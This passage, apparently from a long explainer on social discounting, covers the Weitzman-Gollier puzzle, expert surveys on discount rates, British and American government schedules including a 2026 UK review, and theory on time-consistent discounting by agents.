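The project pays 100, so the planner should accept it after all. The ratio of benefit to cost is 100/5.4, or 18.4, the same as in the present-value calculation. The figure of 550 was high because it included a windfall in a very rich world at full value.

The common rate still declines. In the present-value test, the weights qᵢ don't depend on t, so the rate falls for the same reason as in Weitzman's original average. In the future-value test, the weights shift towards the low-rate scenarios as t grows, fast enough to cancel the rise that Gollier had found.

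### Why logarithmic utility makes Weitzman's formula exact

Weitzman used the plain probabilities pᵢ. These are correct only if marginal utility today is the same in every scenario, which means people would consume the same amount today whatever rate they had just learned.

When people learn that the interest rate is higher, they have a reason to consume less now, because saving is more rewarding, and a reason to consume more now, because their existing capital will produce more over time. If utility is logarithmic (η = 1 in the Ramsey rule), the two effects cancel. Today's consumption is then a fixed fraction of capital, qᵢ equals pᵢ, and Weitzman's formula holds exactly.

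In his 2009 paper on the return to capital, Gollier worked out the other cases. When η is above 1, people consume more today if they learn that the rate is high. An extra unit of consumption today is then worth less in the high-rate scenarios, so the low-rate scenarios gain weight and the correct rate is lower than Weitzman's. When η is below 1, the correct rate is higher than Weitzman's.

We can easily calculate the size of the error in a continuous-time version of the model. If consumption grows at (r − δ)/η, as the Ramsey rule requires, and people plan to use up exactly what their capital can provide, they consume a fraction r − (r − δ)/η of their capital each year. The table applies this formula to the 100-year project with a δ of 4%, which is high but allows a comparison of all three values of η.

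| η | Weight of the 1% scenario | Present value of the 100 | Effective rate at the start | Effective rate over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 10.2 | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 18.4 | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 83% | 30.5 | 2.0% | 1.2% |

All three rates decline towards 1%, and the project passes in every row. Traeger (2012), in *What's the Rate?*, proves more generally that the rate from Weitzman's formula converges to the correct rate at long delays. The present values don't converge, though, because their ratio in the limit depends on the weight each formula gives the 1% scenario. With η = 2, Weitzman's formula undervalues even the most distant benefit by about 40%.

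### Gollier's case against gamma discounting

The 2010 model assumes that everyone learns the true interest rate immediately. In reality, people learn gradually how fast the economy will grow. In *Gamma discounters are short-termist* (a 2014 working paper, published in revised form in 2016), Gollier argues that this gradual learning undermines Weitzman's method, even though discount rates still decline.

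The paper begins with an inconsistency in the original debate. Both plain averages assume a planner who is indifferent to risk, and in the standard model such a planner's marginal utility never changes (η = 0). The Ramsey rule then reduces to r = δ, which makes the interest rate certain, so the puzzle can arise only if the planner cares about risk.

Consider two periods of 30 years. The interest rate for the first period is known, and the rate for the second, r₂, depends on news that arrives in year 30. If D₁ is the discount factor for year 30, the correct factor for year 60 is

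D₂ = D₁ × E[(m/E[m]) × e^(−r₂)]

where E means the expected value, r₂ covers the whole second period, and m is the marginal utility of consumption in year 30. Gamma discounting leaves out the ratio m/E[m]. The omission does no harm if consumption in year 30 is unrelated to the interest rate that follows. If growth shocks persist, however, the two are related. A bad first period leaves people poor in year 30 and also lowers the growth they can expect, which lowers r₂.

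A sure benefit in year 60 is then a form of insurance. Its value in year 30 is highest if r₂ turns out to be low, which is also when people are poor and need that value most. An average that leaves this out undervalues the benefit and gives a discount rate that is too high.

Gollier illustrates the error with an uncertain growth rate that averages about 3.3% a year, stays constant forever, and becomes known only in year 30. He assumes no pure time preference and sets η to 2. The table gives the resulting discount rates and the present values of $100 calculated from them.

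| Delay in years | Correct rate | Gamma discounting rate | Correct value of $100 | Value under gamma discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.66% | 3.66% | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| 60 | 2.68% | 3.66% | $20.00 | $11.11 |
| 120 | 1.83% | 2.54% | $11.11 | $4.76 |
| 180 | 1.42% | 1.94% | $7.69 | $3.03 |

Weitzman's method here gives a benefit 180 years away less than half its proper value, although many economists regard the method as generous to the future. Gollier calls gamma discounters short-termist because of this undervaluation. The paper concludes that Weitzman is "mostly right, but for the wrong reasons".

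The final version, Gollier (2016), adds that gamma discounters are also time-inconsistent when growth shocks persist. A planner who maximises expected wellbeing with a constant rate of pure time preference changes plans only when it learns something new, even if the resulting discount rate for money declines. Gollier had already shown that no objective of this kind produces gamma discounting in every economy, so a gamma discounter might change plans without learning anything new.

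The direction of the error depends on the link between consumption and interest rates. If the two moved in opposite directions, gamma discounting would give rates that were too low. Some market evidence also conflicts with Gollier's model. In the model, investors accept a lower return on long-term bonds because the bonds act as insurance, but Farmer and colleagues' estimates from bond yields included a premium that raised long-term rates. The final version also equates gamma discounting with the local expectations hypothesis, a theory of bond prices that omits any such premium and is inconsistent with the data. This is evidence against using plain averages, whether the premium raises or lowers long-term rates.

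### Prudence and persistent growth

Gollier's preferred argument for declining rates starts from consumption and doesn't require averaging over interest rates. Suppose people expect to be richer in year t but don't know by how much. With the usual utility functions, a shortfall in consumption raises marginal utility by more than an equal surplus lowers it. Uncertainty about future consumption therefore raises the expected value of an extra unit of consumption in year t, which gives people a reason to save more. Economists call this motive prudence.

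If consumption in year t follows a lognormal distribution, the Ramsey rule gains a third term:

r(t) = δ + ημ − ½η²V(t)/t

Here μ is the average yearly growth in the logarithm of consumption, and V(t) is the variance of that logarithm after t years. The last term is the precautionary effect. Whether the rate declines depends only on how fast V(t) grows.

If growth in each year is independent of growth in every other, V(t) = σ²t, where σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth, and the precautionary effect is the same at every delay. As in Cropper and colleagues' example, a decline comes from not knowing the long-run average. With a standard deviation of s for that average,

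V(t) = σ²t + s²t²

and the precautionary effect per year keeps growing. Gollier gives an example with μ = 2%, σ = 4%, s = 1%, η = 2 and no pure time preference. The rate is

r(t) = 3.68% − 0.02% × t

or 1.68% for a benefit 100 years away. Gamma discounting gives 2.51% in the same economy. Ordinary yearly fluctuations take only 0.32 percentage points off the rate at any delay, while not knowing the average takes off 2 points after a century.

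The formula awkwardly implies that the rate becomes negative after 184 years, so a benefit beyond that point would count for more than the same benefit today. This happens because the normal distribution for average growth includes the possibility of permanent economic decline, which dominates at very long delays, just as the lowest rate does in Weitzman's average.

The argument doesn't depend on this kind of uncertainty. *Discounting with fat-tailed economic growth* obtains lower rates for more distant benefits when growth shocks fade slowly, when the volatility of growth is unknown, and when the economy switches between good and bad regimes. All of these models involve persistence, and Gollier relies on work by the financial economists Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron for the claim that real growth shocks do persist. *The valuation of long term investments and sustainable development* goes as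 far as recommending a risk-free rate of 0% for horizons beyond 100 years, compared with twice expected growth for horizons under 20 years, because growth expectations have fallen and the long run is so uncertain.

### Other ways to explain the puzzle

Freeman wanted a solution that kept the planner indifferent to risk, as in the original debate. In the usual utility functions, η measures both dislike of risk and dislike of uneven consumption over time. Freeman separates the two and keeps only the second. Today's consumption is known and can't change, while expected future consumption determines the interest rate. Interest rates are therefore highest when people expect to be richest and an extra unit of consumption matters least. In this model, Weitzman's formula is exactly right, and a planner who uses expected future value will reject some projects that would raise expected wellbeing.

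Gollier doubts that anyone should be indifferent to risk over such long periods. But Weitzman's formula doesn't require that assumption. It is also exact in Gollier's own model if the uncertainty disappears at once and today's consumption can't respond. Logarithmic utility makes the formula exact for the same reason, because today's consumption then doesn't change when the uncertainty disappears.

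Freeman also argues that expected future values are higher when people know less. Suppose two investors hold identical portfolios of Treasury bills and estimate the interest rate without bias, one with a standard error of 1% and the other with 2%. Over 100 years, the better-informed investor's expected future value averages 1.6 times the true value and the other's averages 7.4 times, though both will end up with the same amount of money. Taken alone, this doesn't favour Weitzman, since the same errors inflate an average of discount factors just as much. Freeman replies that a price today should depend on what people know today, but a portfolio's eventual value doesn't.

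Traeger argues that the debate failed to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty about economic growth makes a sure future benefit more valuable, so its discount rate declines. Uncertainty about a project's own return raises the growth rate of its expected payoff the longer the horizon, so a safe project needs a higher return to match it. If a public project is equally likely to return 1% or 7% a year, independently of the economy, its expected payoff after a century equals that of a safe project returning 6.3%. On this view, Gollier's rising rate is the return a safe project needs to match an uncertain one. It gives no reason to neglect the future, and both kinds of uncertainty make long-term investment more attractive.

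Traeger also criticises the 2010 solution, because adjusting probabilities differently for each date could support almost any discounting formula. Buchholz calls the adjustment ad hoc. But the adjustment follows from maximising expected wellbeing, so Gollier and Weitzman were not free to choose it, which weakens this criticism. The solution's more doubtful assumptions are that everyone learns the rate at once and saves optimally afterwards.

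*Discounting the Long-Distant Future* (Buchholz and Schumacher, 2008) agrees with Gollier that the planner should average future outcomes, but supports Weitzman's conclusion that the discount rate should decline. Buchholz and Schumacher argue that time runs in one direction, so the risk in a long-term investment falls on the future. They therefore average future outcomes, but by their utility instead of their money value, and find the safe payoff that would be as good as the uncertain return on investment. Over 100 years, that safe payoff is 550 if the planner is indifferent to risk (η = 0), 55 if η is 1, and 5.4 if η is 2. The project pays 100, so it becomes acceptable once η exceeds about 0.86, when the safe payoff falls below 100.

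In Buchholz and Schumacher's model, the effective rate rises with the delay if η is below 1, stays constant if η is 1, and declines if η is above 1. It equals Weitzman's rate at η = 2. The 2010 model gives Weitzman's rate at η = 1 because it considers a small addition to what people already consume, while Buchholz and Schumacher treat the investment's payoff as everything the future generation has.

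### What is settled and what is still in dispute

Most economists who have worked on the puzzle accept that sure benefits in the distant future deserve a lower discount rate if uncertainty about growth or the return on capital persists, and that a plain average of future values does not justify a rising rate for such benefits. They have not agreed on the best justification for the lower rate. Buchholz thinks Weitzman's method suits certain decisions, such as choosing technologies now to meet a fixed limit on greenhouse gases later, when the cost of meeting the limit will become clear only after the choice. For other decisions, Buchholz prefers to derive declining rates from risk aversion or slowing growth.

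Szabolcs Szekeres rejects the consensus. Szekeres (2015), in *The Mechanics of the Weitzman-Gollier Puzzles*, extends the comparison to risk-averse planners and finds that Weitzman's method gives declining rates only when risk aversion is below 1, and rising rates when it is above 1. Szekeres (2017), in *Checking Gollier and Weitzman's solution of the "Weitzman-Gollier puzzle"*, works through a numerical version of a model similar to theirs and concludes that Weitzman discounting is wrong. Under Gollier and Weitzman's 2010 assumptions, the optimality condition makes the two tests equivalent and the declining rate follows, so the disagreement must come from how the models are set up.

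How much the discount rate should decline is much less certain than whether it should. A history of interest rates, such as the one Newell and Pizer used, is not enough to calculate the amount, because the correct weights also depend on how rich people are when rates are high or low. The rate also needs adjusting for risky benefits, down for a flood barrier that is most valuable in a poor future and up for a railway that is most valuable in a rich one. Buchholz also cites Nicholas Stern's objection that climate policy is a choice between whole paths of growth and emissions rather than a small project. A discount rate calculated along one path can't settle which path to take.

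## What experts recommend and what governments use

Theory and historical data are consistent with a wide range of discount rates, so researchers have also asked people which rate they would choose. The answers vary greatly. Weitzman treated this variation as uncertainty about the right rate, which produces a discount rate that declines over time, but treating it this way is justified only for some kinds of disagreement.

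### Weitzman's survey of 2,160 economists

Weitzman reported the best-known survey in a 2001 article, *Gamma Discounting*. He emailed economists with doctorates and asked what real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate they would use to discount the expected costs and benefits of projects to limit climate change. The 2,160 answers ranged from −3% to 27%, with a mean of 3.96% and a standard deviation of 2.94%.

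Weitzman gave every answer equal weight and averaged the discount factors. Because the answers were spread out much like a gamma distribution, he could use the gamma formula instead of adding up 2,160 exponentials. With his mean and standard deviation, the marginal rate after t years is

F(t) = 3.96%/(1 + 0.0218t)

He then proposed a simpler schedule for practical use: 4% for the first 5 years, 3% for years 6 to 25, 2% for years 26 to 75, 1% for years 76 to 300, and zero after that. The table compares the two.

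| Delay in years | Marginal rate, gamma formula | Marginal rate, proposed schedule | Discount factor, gamma formula | Discount factor, proposed schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3% | 3% | 0.699 | 0.705 |
| 50 | 1.9% | 2% | 0.262 | 0.273 |
| 100 | 1.2% | 1% | 0.122 | 0.129 |
| 200 | 0.7% | 1% | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 300 | 0.5% | 1% | 0.026 | 0.017 |

The schedule follows the formula closely for the first 200 years. Under both, a benefit 200 years away is worth about 130 times what it would be at a constant 3.96% rate. After year 300, the schedule adds no further discount, so a benefit in year 1,000 counts for as much as one in year 300, compared with only 13% as much under the formula.

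The smooth gamma curve also obscures a problem with the raw answers. If Weitzman had averaged them directly, the one or more economists who said −3% would eventually have outweighed everyone else. A discount factor at −3% grows by about 3% a year, so even a single such answer among the 2,160 emailed replies would push the average factor above 1 within 256 years. After that, a benefit would count for more than the same benefit today. A gamma distribution avoids this by allowing only positive rates, but it also discards the negative answers.

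The method of fitting the curve also affects how much distant benefits are worth. Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, fitted a gamma distribution to the positive answers by maximum likelihood, which finds the curve that makes the observed answers most probable. Their curve has almost the same mean as Weitzman's but a standard deviation of only 2.5%. On their curve, the marginal rate after 200 years is 1.0% instead of 0.7%, and one unit of benefit at that date is worth 0.027 instead of 0.047, a reduction of more than 40%.

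### Forecasts and moral views

Freeman and Groom's main objection is that the economists may have interpreted Weitzman's question in different ways. Some may have read "interest rate" as a question about markets and estimated the future return on safe investments, while others may have taken the mention of climate change as a question about fairness between generations and given a moral opinion. Weitzman's accompanying text also invited a "gut feeling", so some economists may have answered without careful reasoning.

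Whether the experts' answers are moral views or forecasts matters because forecasts have a right answer. Suppose 500 economists give a discount rate of 1% and another 500 give 7%. If these are moral views, asking another thousand people would only measure the disagreement more precisely. A planner who wants to give each view equal weight might average the discount factors, which gives 0.184 for a benefit 100 years away. But if the answers are independent, unbiased forecasts of the same number, their errors largely cancel. The mean of 4% is then accurate to within about a tenth of a percentage point, and the right discount factor is close to 0.018, about a tenth of the planner's figure.

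For forecasts, Freeman and Groom derive the certainty-equivalent rate

R(t) = r̄ − σ²t/2n

where r̄ is the mean forecast, σ is the standard deviation of the individual errors, and n is the number of independent forecasters. The decline depends on σ²/n, the uncertainty left after pooling the forecasts. With Weitzman's standard deviation and 2,160 independent forecasters, the rate falls by less than a hundredth of a percentage point over 400 years.

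Economists read the same journals and study the same data, so their forecasts aren't independent. Freeman and Groom therefore ask how many independent experts would provide as much information as the whole sample. We can't tell from Weitzman's survey, because he didn't ask people how they reached their numbers, so Freeman and Groom try values from 1,000 down to 12. Even with 12, the 400-year rate is 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under gamma discounting.

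They then apply the schedules to real streams of costs and benefits. In the table, "forecasts" assumes the equivalent of 12 independent experts, and "moral views" uses gamma discounting.

| Present value of | Forecasts | Moral views | Constant 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from one ton of carbon | $5.35 | $15.93 | $5.71 |
| Benefits of the HS2 railway from London to Birmingham | £12.9bn | £21.0bn | £14.0bn |
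| Dismantling Britain's closed nuclear power stations | £37.6bn | £45.0bn | £39.1bn |
| The same nuclear costs, 50 years later | £4.9bn | £13.4bn | £5.3bn |

Under the forecast interpretation, values are within 10% of those at a constant 4%, so the declining schedule has almost no practical effect. The moral interpretation triples the estimated damage from carbon but changes the current nuclear costs much less, because most of that money will be spent fairly soon.

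How convincing this is depends on how much of the forecasting error the experts share. An unforeseen technology that changed the return on capital, for example, would make all the forecasts wrong in the same direction, and surveying more experts wouldn't reduce that error. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of forecasters provides no more information than two independent ones. Applying the gamma formula to the remaining uncertainty gives a marginal rate of 1.9% after a century, which is closer to the 1.2% from Weitzman's original method than to the 3.4% implied by 12 independent experts. Freeman and Groom have shown that a spread of opinions doesn't measure uncertainty about the future, but the true uncertainty could still be large.

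Treating the answers as moral views doesn't automatically support Weitzman's method either. Majority voting, for instance, would select the median answer and apply it at every delay, so the rate would not decline. Freeman and Groom cite a model by Elyès Jouini, Jean-Michel Marin and Clotilde Napp in which experts with different views trade with one another. The impatient experts consume more early on and leave the later years to the patient ones, whose views then dominate the long-run rate. The model produces Weitzman's average only if wealth multiplied by the rate of pure time preference is the same for every expert. The most patient experts would then have to be the richest, and there is no obvious reason for a government to assume that.

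Many answers probably mix forecasts with moral judgements, because applying the Ramsey rule requires both a forecast of growth and moral judgements about δ and η. Freeman and Groom recommend pooling the two separately, which again makes the schedule flatter than Weitzman's.

### Asking specialists for the separate parts

In a later survey, *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) asked over 200 academics who had published on social discounting about the components of the discount rate separately. They asked each one to imagine advising an international organisation on public projects that affect several generations. For horizons of more than 100 years, the experts gave global values for growth in consumption, pure time preference, the parameter η from the Ramsey rule and the risk-free interest rate. They also recommended a discount rate, which didn't have to follow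 from their other answers.

The median recommendation in Drupp and colleagues' survey was 2% and the mean 2.3%, compared with 3% and 4% in Weitzman's. The lower figures don't show that economists changed their minds, because Drupp and colleagues surveyed a much more specialised group and asked them to treat the benefits as already adjusted for risk. Weitzman asked about expected benefits, so some of his respondents may have added a margin for risk to the rate itself.

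Individual recommendations ranged from 0% to 10%, but 92% of the experts would accept at least one rate between 1% and 3%, and more than three quarters would accept 2%. Drupp and colleagues call this a surprising degree of consensus. It is progress compared with answers between −3% and 27%, but a benefit 100 years away is still worth seven times as much at 1% as at 3%, and a benefit 200 years away is worth 55 times as much.

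The experts disagreed most about pure time preference. Zero, the rate Ramsey favored, was the most common answer, but the median was 0.5% and the mean 1.1%. These answers don't support the claim in a 2014 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) that there was a broad consensus for a rate at or near zero. The experts thought moral considerations should count more than forecasts of market returns in choosing a discount rate, and most wanted to use both.

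Most respondents also departed from the Ramsey rule. When Drupp and colleagues put each expert's own values for δ, η and g into the formula, the result often differed widely from the rate that expert recommended. In their comments, experts mentioned uncertainty, the rising value of things markets don't price such as wild nature, and ideas of fairness that a sum of discounted wellbeing leaves out. A government that puts the average δ, η and g from a survey into the formula may therefore get a rate that few of those experts would endorse.

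### Risk, philosophers and the public

Most public projects have risky benefits, so a single risk-free rate is not enough to evaluate them. In 2023, Gollier, Frederick van der Ploeg and Jiakun Zheng surveyed economists, asking for discount rates for investments with different kinds of risk. Respondents adjusted their rates for risk, but by less than financial markets do. Gollier and colleagues called this gap the discounting premium puzzle. If economists' rates vary too little with risk, a government that follows them will favour projects that pay off mainly in good times over those that protect people in bad times.

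Surveys of economists also leave open whether economists are the right people to ask. Frikk Nesje, Drupp, Freeman and Groom also surveyed philosophers. The two groups' recommendations led to similar climate policies, though for different reasons. This agreement is useful to a government that only needs a rate, but it offers less guidance if circumstances change. When growth slows, for example, someone who discounts because of expected growth should revise the rate, while someone who discounts because of pure time preference has no reason to.

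Richard Tol went further in 2025 and used the answers of 79,272 members of the public. The democratic argument for this is that specialists have no special authority over the rate if it expresses a moral judgement about future generations. Drupp and colleagues acknowledge this argument but reply that the questions are complex enough for specialists to have an important role. Following Freeman and Groom's distinction, specialists could forecast growth and interest rates while the public has more say over δ and η. But surveys of the public often ask how people would trade their own money over months or years, as Thaler did. The answers describe personal impatience, and applying them to people who aren't born yet requires a further argument.

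### Britain's declining schedule

Britain adopted declining discount rates in 2003 through the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for judging public spending. By 2014, France, Norway and Denmark also recommended them. Before 2003, the Treasury had based its rate on what money would earn if left in the private sector. It replaced that rate with one of 3.5%, derived from the Ramsey rule plus an allowance for catastrophic risk.

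That rate applied only to the first 30 years. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), issued in February, shortly before the rules changed, set 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% for years 76 to 125, citing uncertainty about future parameter values. These are marginal rates, so a benefit in year 100 is discounted at 3.5% for 30 years, 3.0% for the next 45 and 2.5% for the last 25. It is worth about 58% more than at a constant 3.5%.

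HM Treasury required a second calculation, without pure time preference (impatience), for projects lasting more than 50 years. Its discount rate started at 3.0% and fell in steps to 0.86% after year 300. The Treasury added this calculation in response to Stern's view that pure time preference is hard to defend when a project takes wealth irreversibly from future people. Officials had to report both results, and the difference between them showed the effect of pure time preference alone.

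### The 2026 review

In December 2025 the government appointed Freeman and Groom to review the rate. They had been writing about discounting surveys for more than a decade. Their work included a survey of people with an interest in the rate, meetings with academic experts from several countries and a new analysis of British economic data. They reported on 30 June 2026.

Freeman and Groom recommended a headline rate of 3%, made up of a risk-free rate of 2% and a premium of 1% for risk. To estimate the risk-free part they updated the Ramsey rule, lowering growth from 2% to 1.5% and raising η from 1 to 1.25. They also subtracted 0.5% for the precautionary effect of rare economic disasters:

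0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%

They rounded this up to 2% after comparing it with other evidence. 20-year inflation-linked government bonds were yielding 2.2% above inflation, and the survey answers and foreign guidelines also pointed to about 2%.

The 1% for risk is the same size as the old allowance for catastrophe but has a new justification. Public projects tend to pay off more when the economy does well, which makes their benefits less valuable than guaranteed ones. The reviewers' welfare model gave a premium of about 0.5%, while their estimate from financial markets was 1.9%. Survey respondents suggested about 1%, again below the market figure. The final 1% is a compromise between these estimates.

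The table compares the old schedule with the one the reviewers recommended. "Social insurance" means projects that help most in a disaster, such as pandemic preparation.

| | Old schedule | Recommended, standard projects | Recommended, social insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 0 to 30 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Years 31 to 75 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Years 76 to 125 | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| Value today of £1 million in 100 years | £50,800 | £77,800 | £339,000 |

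For standard projects, the new schedule would raise the value of a benefit 100 years away by just over half. The result is almost exactly the £77,400 given by the Treasury's old test without pure time preference, even though the reviewers kept pure time preference at 0.5%. Lower growth and the allowance for disasters account for the increase, which many critics of the old rate expected to come from a change in ethics. Classing a project as social insurance rather than standard has a larger effect, multiplying the value by more than four. A department could therefore gain a great deal from this classification, but the reviewers would allow it only in exceptional cases and with the Treasury's consent.

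The rate now declines by 0.75 percentage points instead of a full point. The old schedule relied on models fitted to American interest rates. Freeman and Groom instead used British consumption data from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary shocks to growth had been too small and short-lived to produce much of a decline. The rate fell substantially only when they allowed for the possibility of the economy entering a different long-term growth regime. Many survey respondents expected something of this kind, with growth slowing from 1.5% to 1% over the next century. With η at 1.25, a slowdown of that size would lower the Ramsey rate by about 0.6 points even if it were certain. Some of the support for a declining rate in the survey may therefore come from pessimism about growth rather than uncertainty about it.

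This use of a survey differs from Weitzman's. The reviewers treated respondents' forecasts as evidence about growth and their moral opinions as evidence about δ and η. The schedule falls because growth may change, and the spread of opinions about the right discount rate doesn't enter the calculation directly. Respondents strongly supported declining rates and starting from social welfare instead of market returns.

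The reviewers would stop using the schedule beyond 125 years. Small changes in the assumptions have such large effects over these periods that they prefer a separate analysis of how a project, such as dismantling nuclear power stations, would affect people's welfare. The Treasury had already limited present-value calculations to 125 years in 2018. British officials have therefore applied Weitzman's argument mainly to shorter delays, although its effects are largest at delays of several centuries.

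The reviewers also wanted to abolish the second calculation without pure time preference. They thought a present value should reflect the government's single best judgement, and that officials should show the undiscounted benefits in each year so that ministers can consider fairness separately. This would simplify appraisals and prevent departments from quoting whichever result suits them. But it would also hide how much an appraisal's result depends on δ, the parameter experts disagreed about most in Drupp and colleagues' survey.

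Health would no longer have its own discount rate of 1.5%. Departments would convert health benefits into money, let their value rise as people become richer, and discount them like everything else. If the value of health grows by 2% a year, a rate of 3% has nearly the same effect as a rate of 1% on health itself. Some health economists doubt that health and money are so easily exchanged. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, Hayden Holmes points out that nobody can trade or save health as they can money, and that many people would accept slightly worse health now to be healthier later.

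The Treasury announced the cut to 3% in September 2026, as part of a plan to increase investment. Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026) quotes the Treasury as saying the change would give transport, housing and social infrastructure a "fairer hearing". Chancellor John Healey confirmed the new rate in the Budget on 28 October. The University of York reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years. The previous rate dated from 2003 and used a growth assumption based on the years 1949 to 1999, so regular reviews may prove as important as the half-point cut.

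### The American Circular A-4

The United States adopted a declining schedule and then abandoned it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's staff, issues Circular A-4, the guidance federal agencies use to calculate the costs and benefits of new regulations. In the 2003 version, OMB asked agencies to use constant rates of 3%, based on the return on government bonds, and 7%, based on the pre-tax return on private capital. For rules affecting later generations, agencies could add a calculation at a lower positive rate.

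In November 2023, OMB replaced this with a rate based on more recent bond yields, which started at 2.0% and fell in steps to 1.1% for the most distant effects. As in Britain, the rate declined because future rates are uncertain. The 2.0% excluded any premium for risk, so it corresponds to the 2% risk-free part of the British rate, not the 3% headline rate. It also equals the median in Drupp and colleagues' survey. However, the three figures are not fully independent evidence, because Freeman and Groom worked on both the survey and the British review, and government bond yields influenced all three.

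Under the 2023 circular, a regulation's benefits of $1 million in 100 years had a present value of at least $138,000. Under the 2003 version, they were worth about $52,000 at a 3% discount rate and $1,150 at 7%. An agency could therefore justify spending 120 times as much under the new rules as under the old 7% rate.

In January 2025 President Donald Trump issued an executive order on deregulation that directed OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and bring back the 2003 version. This returned federal agencies to constant rates of 3% and 7%. The change didn't rest on new evidence about growth or interest rates. Britain lowered its own rate less than two years later.

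## When a declining rate leads an agent to change its plans

A discount curve describes how an agent weighs the future at one moment. Whether the agent keeps to its plans depends on the curve it uses later, so two agents that start with the same curve can behave differently over time.

### The same choice on Monday and on Tuesday

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) give an example in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*. An agent knows on Monday that on Tuesday it will choose between 16 units of money that day and 30 units on Wednesday. It multiplies the value of money t days away by 1/(1+t). On Monday the 16 is worth 16/2 = 8 and the 30 is worth 30/3 = 10, so the agent plans to wait for the 30. On Tuesday the 16 is worth its full 16 and the 30 is worth 30/2 = 15, so the agent changes its plan and takes the 16.

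Nothing has changed except that a day has passed. On Monday, the agent values a payment a third less if it comes on Wednesday instead of Tuesday, but by Tuesday the same delay reduces the payment's value by half. An exponential discounter can't have this problem, because a day's wait always reduces a payment's value by the same proportion. If that proportion is a third, the two payments are worth 10.7 and 13.3 on Monday and 16 and 20 on Tuesday, so the agent prefers to wait on both days.

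Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied the same conflict in a person who spreads a fixed stock of goods over time and is free to reconsider. Suppose 110 units must last three days and utility is logarithmic, so the best plan divides the stock in proportion to the discount weights. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the person plans to consume 60, 30 and 20 units. The next day 50 units are left, but the weights on the two remaining days are now 1 and 1/2, so the person consumes about 33 instead of the planned 30 and leaves about 17 for the last day. Strotz called people who keep overspending their own plans this way spendthrifts.

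### Curves tied to dates and curves that slide

Strotz traced the problem to a distinction that other economists had overlooked. The weight he gave to drinking champagne on 26 September might depend on how far away that day was, or on the date itself, which was his birthday. Only a weight based on distance changes as the day approaches. The distinction was easy to miss because it has no effect in a theory with only one present moment.

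The same distinction applies to declining discount rates. In *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, Rasmusen (2008) imagines planning in 2008 for his eight-year-old daughter. He uses a rate of 10% a year until 2015 and 5% from then until 2025, because he expects her to become less impatient. In 2014 he will still want to discount the year from 2015 to 2016 at 5%, so he will keep his plan even though the rate declines. He would change it only if he applied 10% to whichever seven years came next, because he would then discount the year from 2015 to 2016 at 5% when planning in 2008 but at 10% when planning in 2014.

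The shape of the curve is the same in both cases. Rasmusen also takes a true hyperbola, 1/(1+0.1t), and works out the yearly rates it implies, which start at 10% and fall to 7% by the sixth year. Someone who assigns those rates to particular calendar years will never want to change plans. Conversely, a sliding curve causes trouble even if it makes people too patient. A person who always cares little about the current year and a lot about later ones will plan a great feast for 2015 and then, in 2015, put it off again. (Rasmusen uses "exponential" for any curve tied to dates, which is wider than the usual meaning.)

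Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that are easy to confuse:

- Preferences are stationary if the ranking of two payments depends only on their sizes and the gap between them, and not on how far away they are.
- They are time-invariant if the agent applies the same rule at every date, measured from the present.
- They are time-consistent if the agent ranks two dated payments the same way whenever it considers them.

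Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. A declining curve is not stationary, so an agent that uses one has to give up either time invariance or time consistency. Millner and Heal (2018) point out that some economists have defined time consistency so that it also requires the other two properties. This makes consistency look harder to achieve than it is, including for groups whose members disagree about the rate.

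In Richard Thaler's experiment on human impatience, subjects wanted much higher yearly rates for short delays than for long ones, but they answered all the questions on one occasion. Their answers show that their preferences weren't stationary, but not that they would later have changed their minds. Halevy therefore questioned students twice. They first chose between a payment and a slightly larger one a week later, both for the present and for a date several weeks ahead. When that date came, they made the later choice again. More than half of the students were time-consistent, but only three quarters of those had stationary preferences. About half of the inconsistent students had stationary preferences, so a declining discount curve can't explain why they changed their minds.

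### Lattimore and Hutter's theorem

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, worked out exactly which rules are safe for an agent that acts in discrete steps. They allow the agent to use a completely different curve at every step. Let Dₖ(t) be the weight that the agent gives at step k to a reward arriving at step t. The agent is time-consistent in every possible environment exactly when, for each k, there is a positive number cₖ such that

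Dₖ(t) = cₖD₁(t) for all t ≥ k

In words, the later weights must be a rescaling of the earlier ones.

Rescaling is enough to keep the best plan the best, because multiplying every weight by cₖ multiplies the value of every plan by cₖ.

To see that nothing else will do, consider an environment that offers only a choice between a reward of x at step s and a reward of y at step t. At step 1 the agent is indifferent if xD₁(s) = yD₁(t). If the agent at step k is to agree with its earlier self about every choice of this kind, it must be indifferent between the same pairs of rewards, which requires

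Dₖ(s)/Dₖ(t) = D₁(s)/D₁(t)

The ratio between the agent's weights on any two future steps has to stay the same as time passes, so the later curve must be a multiple of the earlier one. Miller and Yampolskiy's agent fails this test because on Monday it weights Tuesday and Wednesday 3 to 2, but on Tuesday it weights them 2 to 1.

The theorem also shows why exponential discounting is special. Under sliding discounting, the weight depends only on the delay, so Dₖ(t) = f(t − k) for some function f. Applying the theorem to steps 1 and 2 gives f(t − 2) = c₂f(t − 1) for every t from 2 onwards. Writing n for t − 2 and γ for 1/c₂, this becomes

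f(n + 1) = γf(n), and therefore f(n) = γⁿf(0)

Each extra step of delay must multiply the weight by the same number, which is exponential discounting. Strotz had proved the equivalent result for continuous time. He explained that someone deciding in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 will confirm the decision in 1957 only if the relative importance of the two years hasn't changed.

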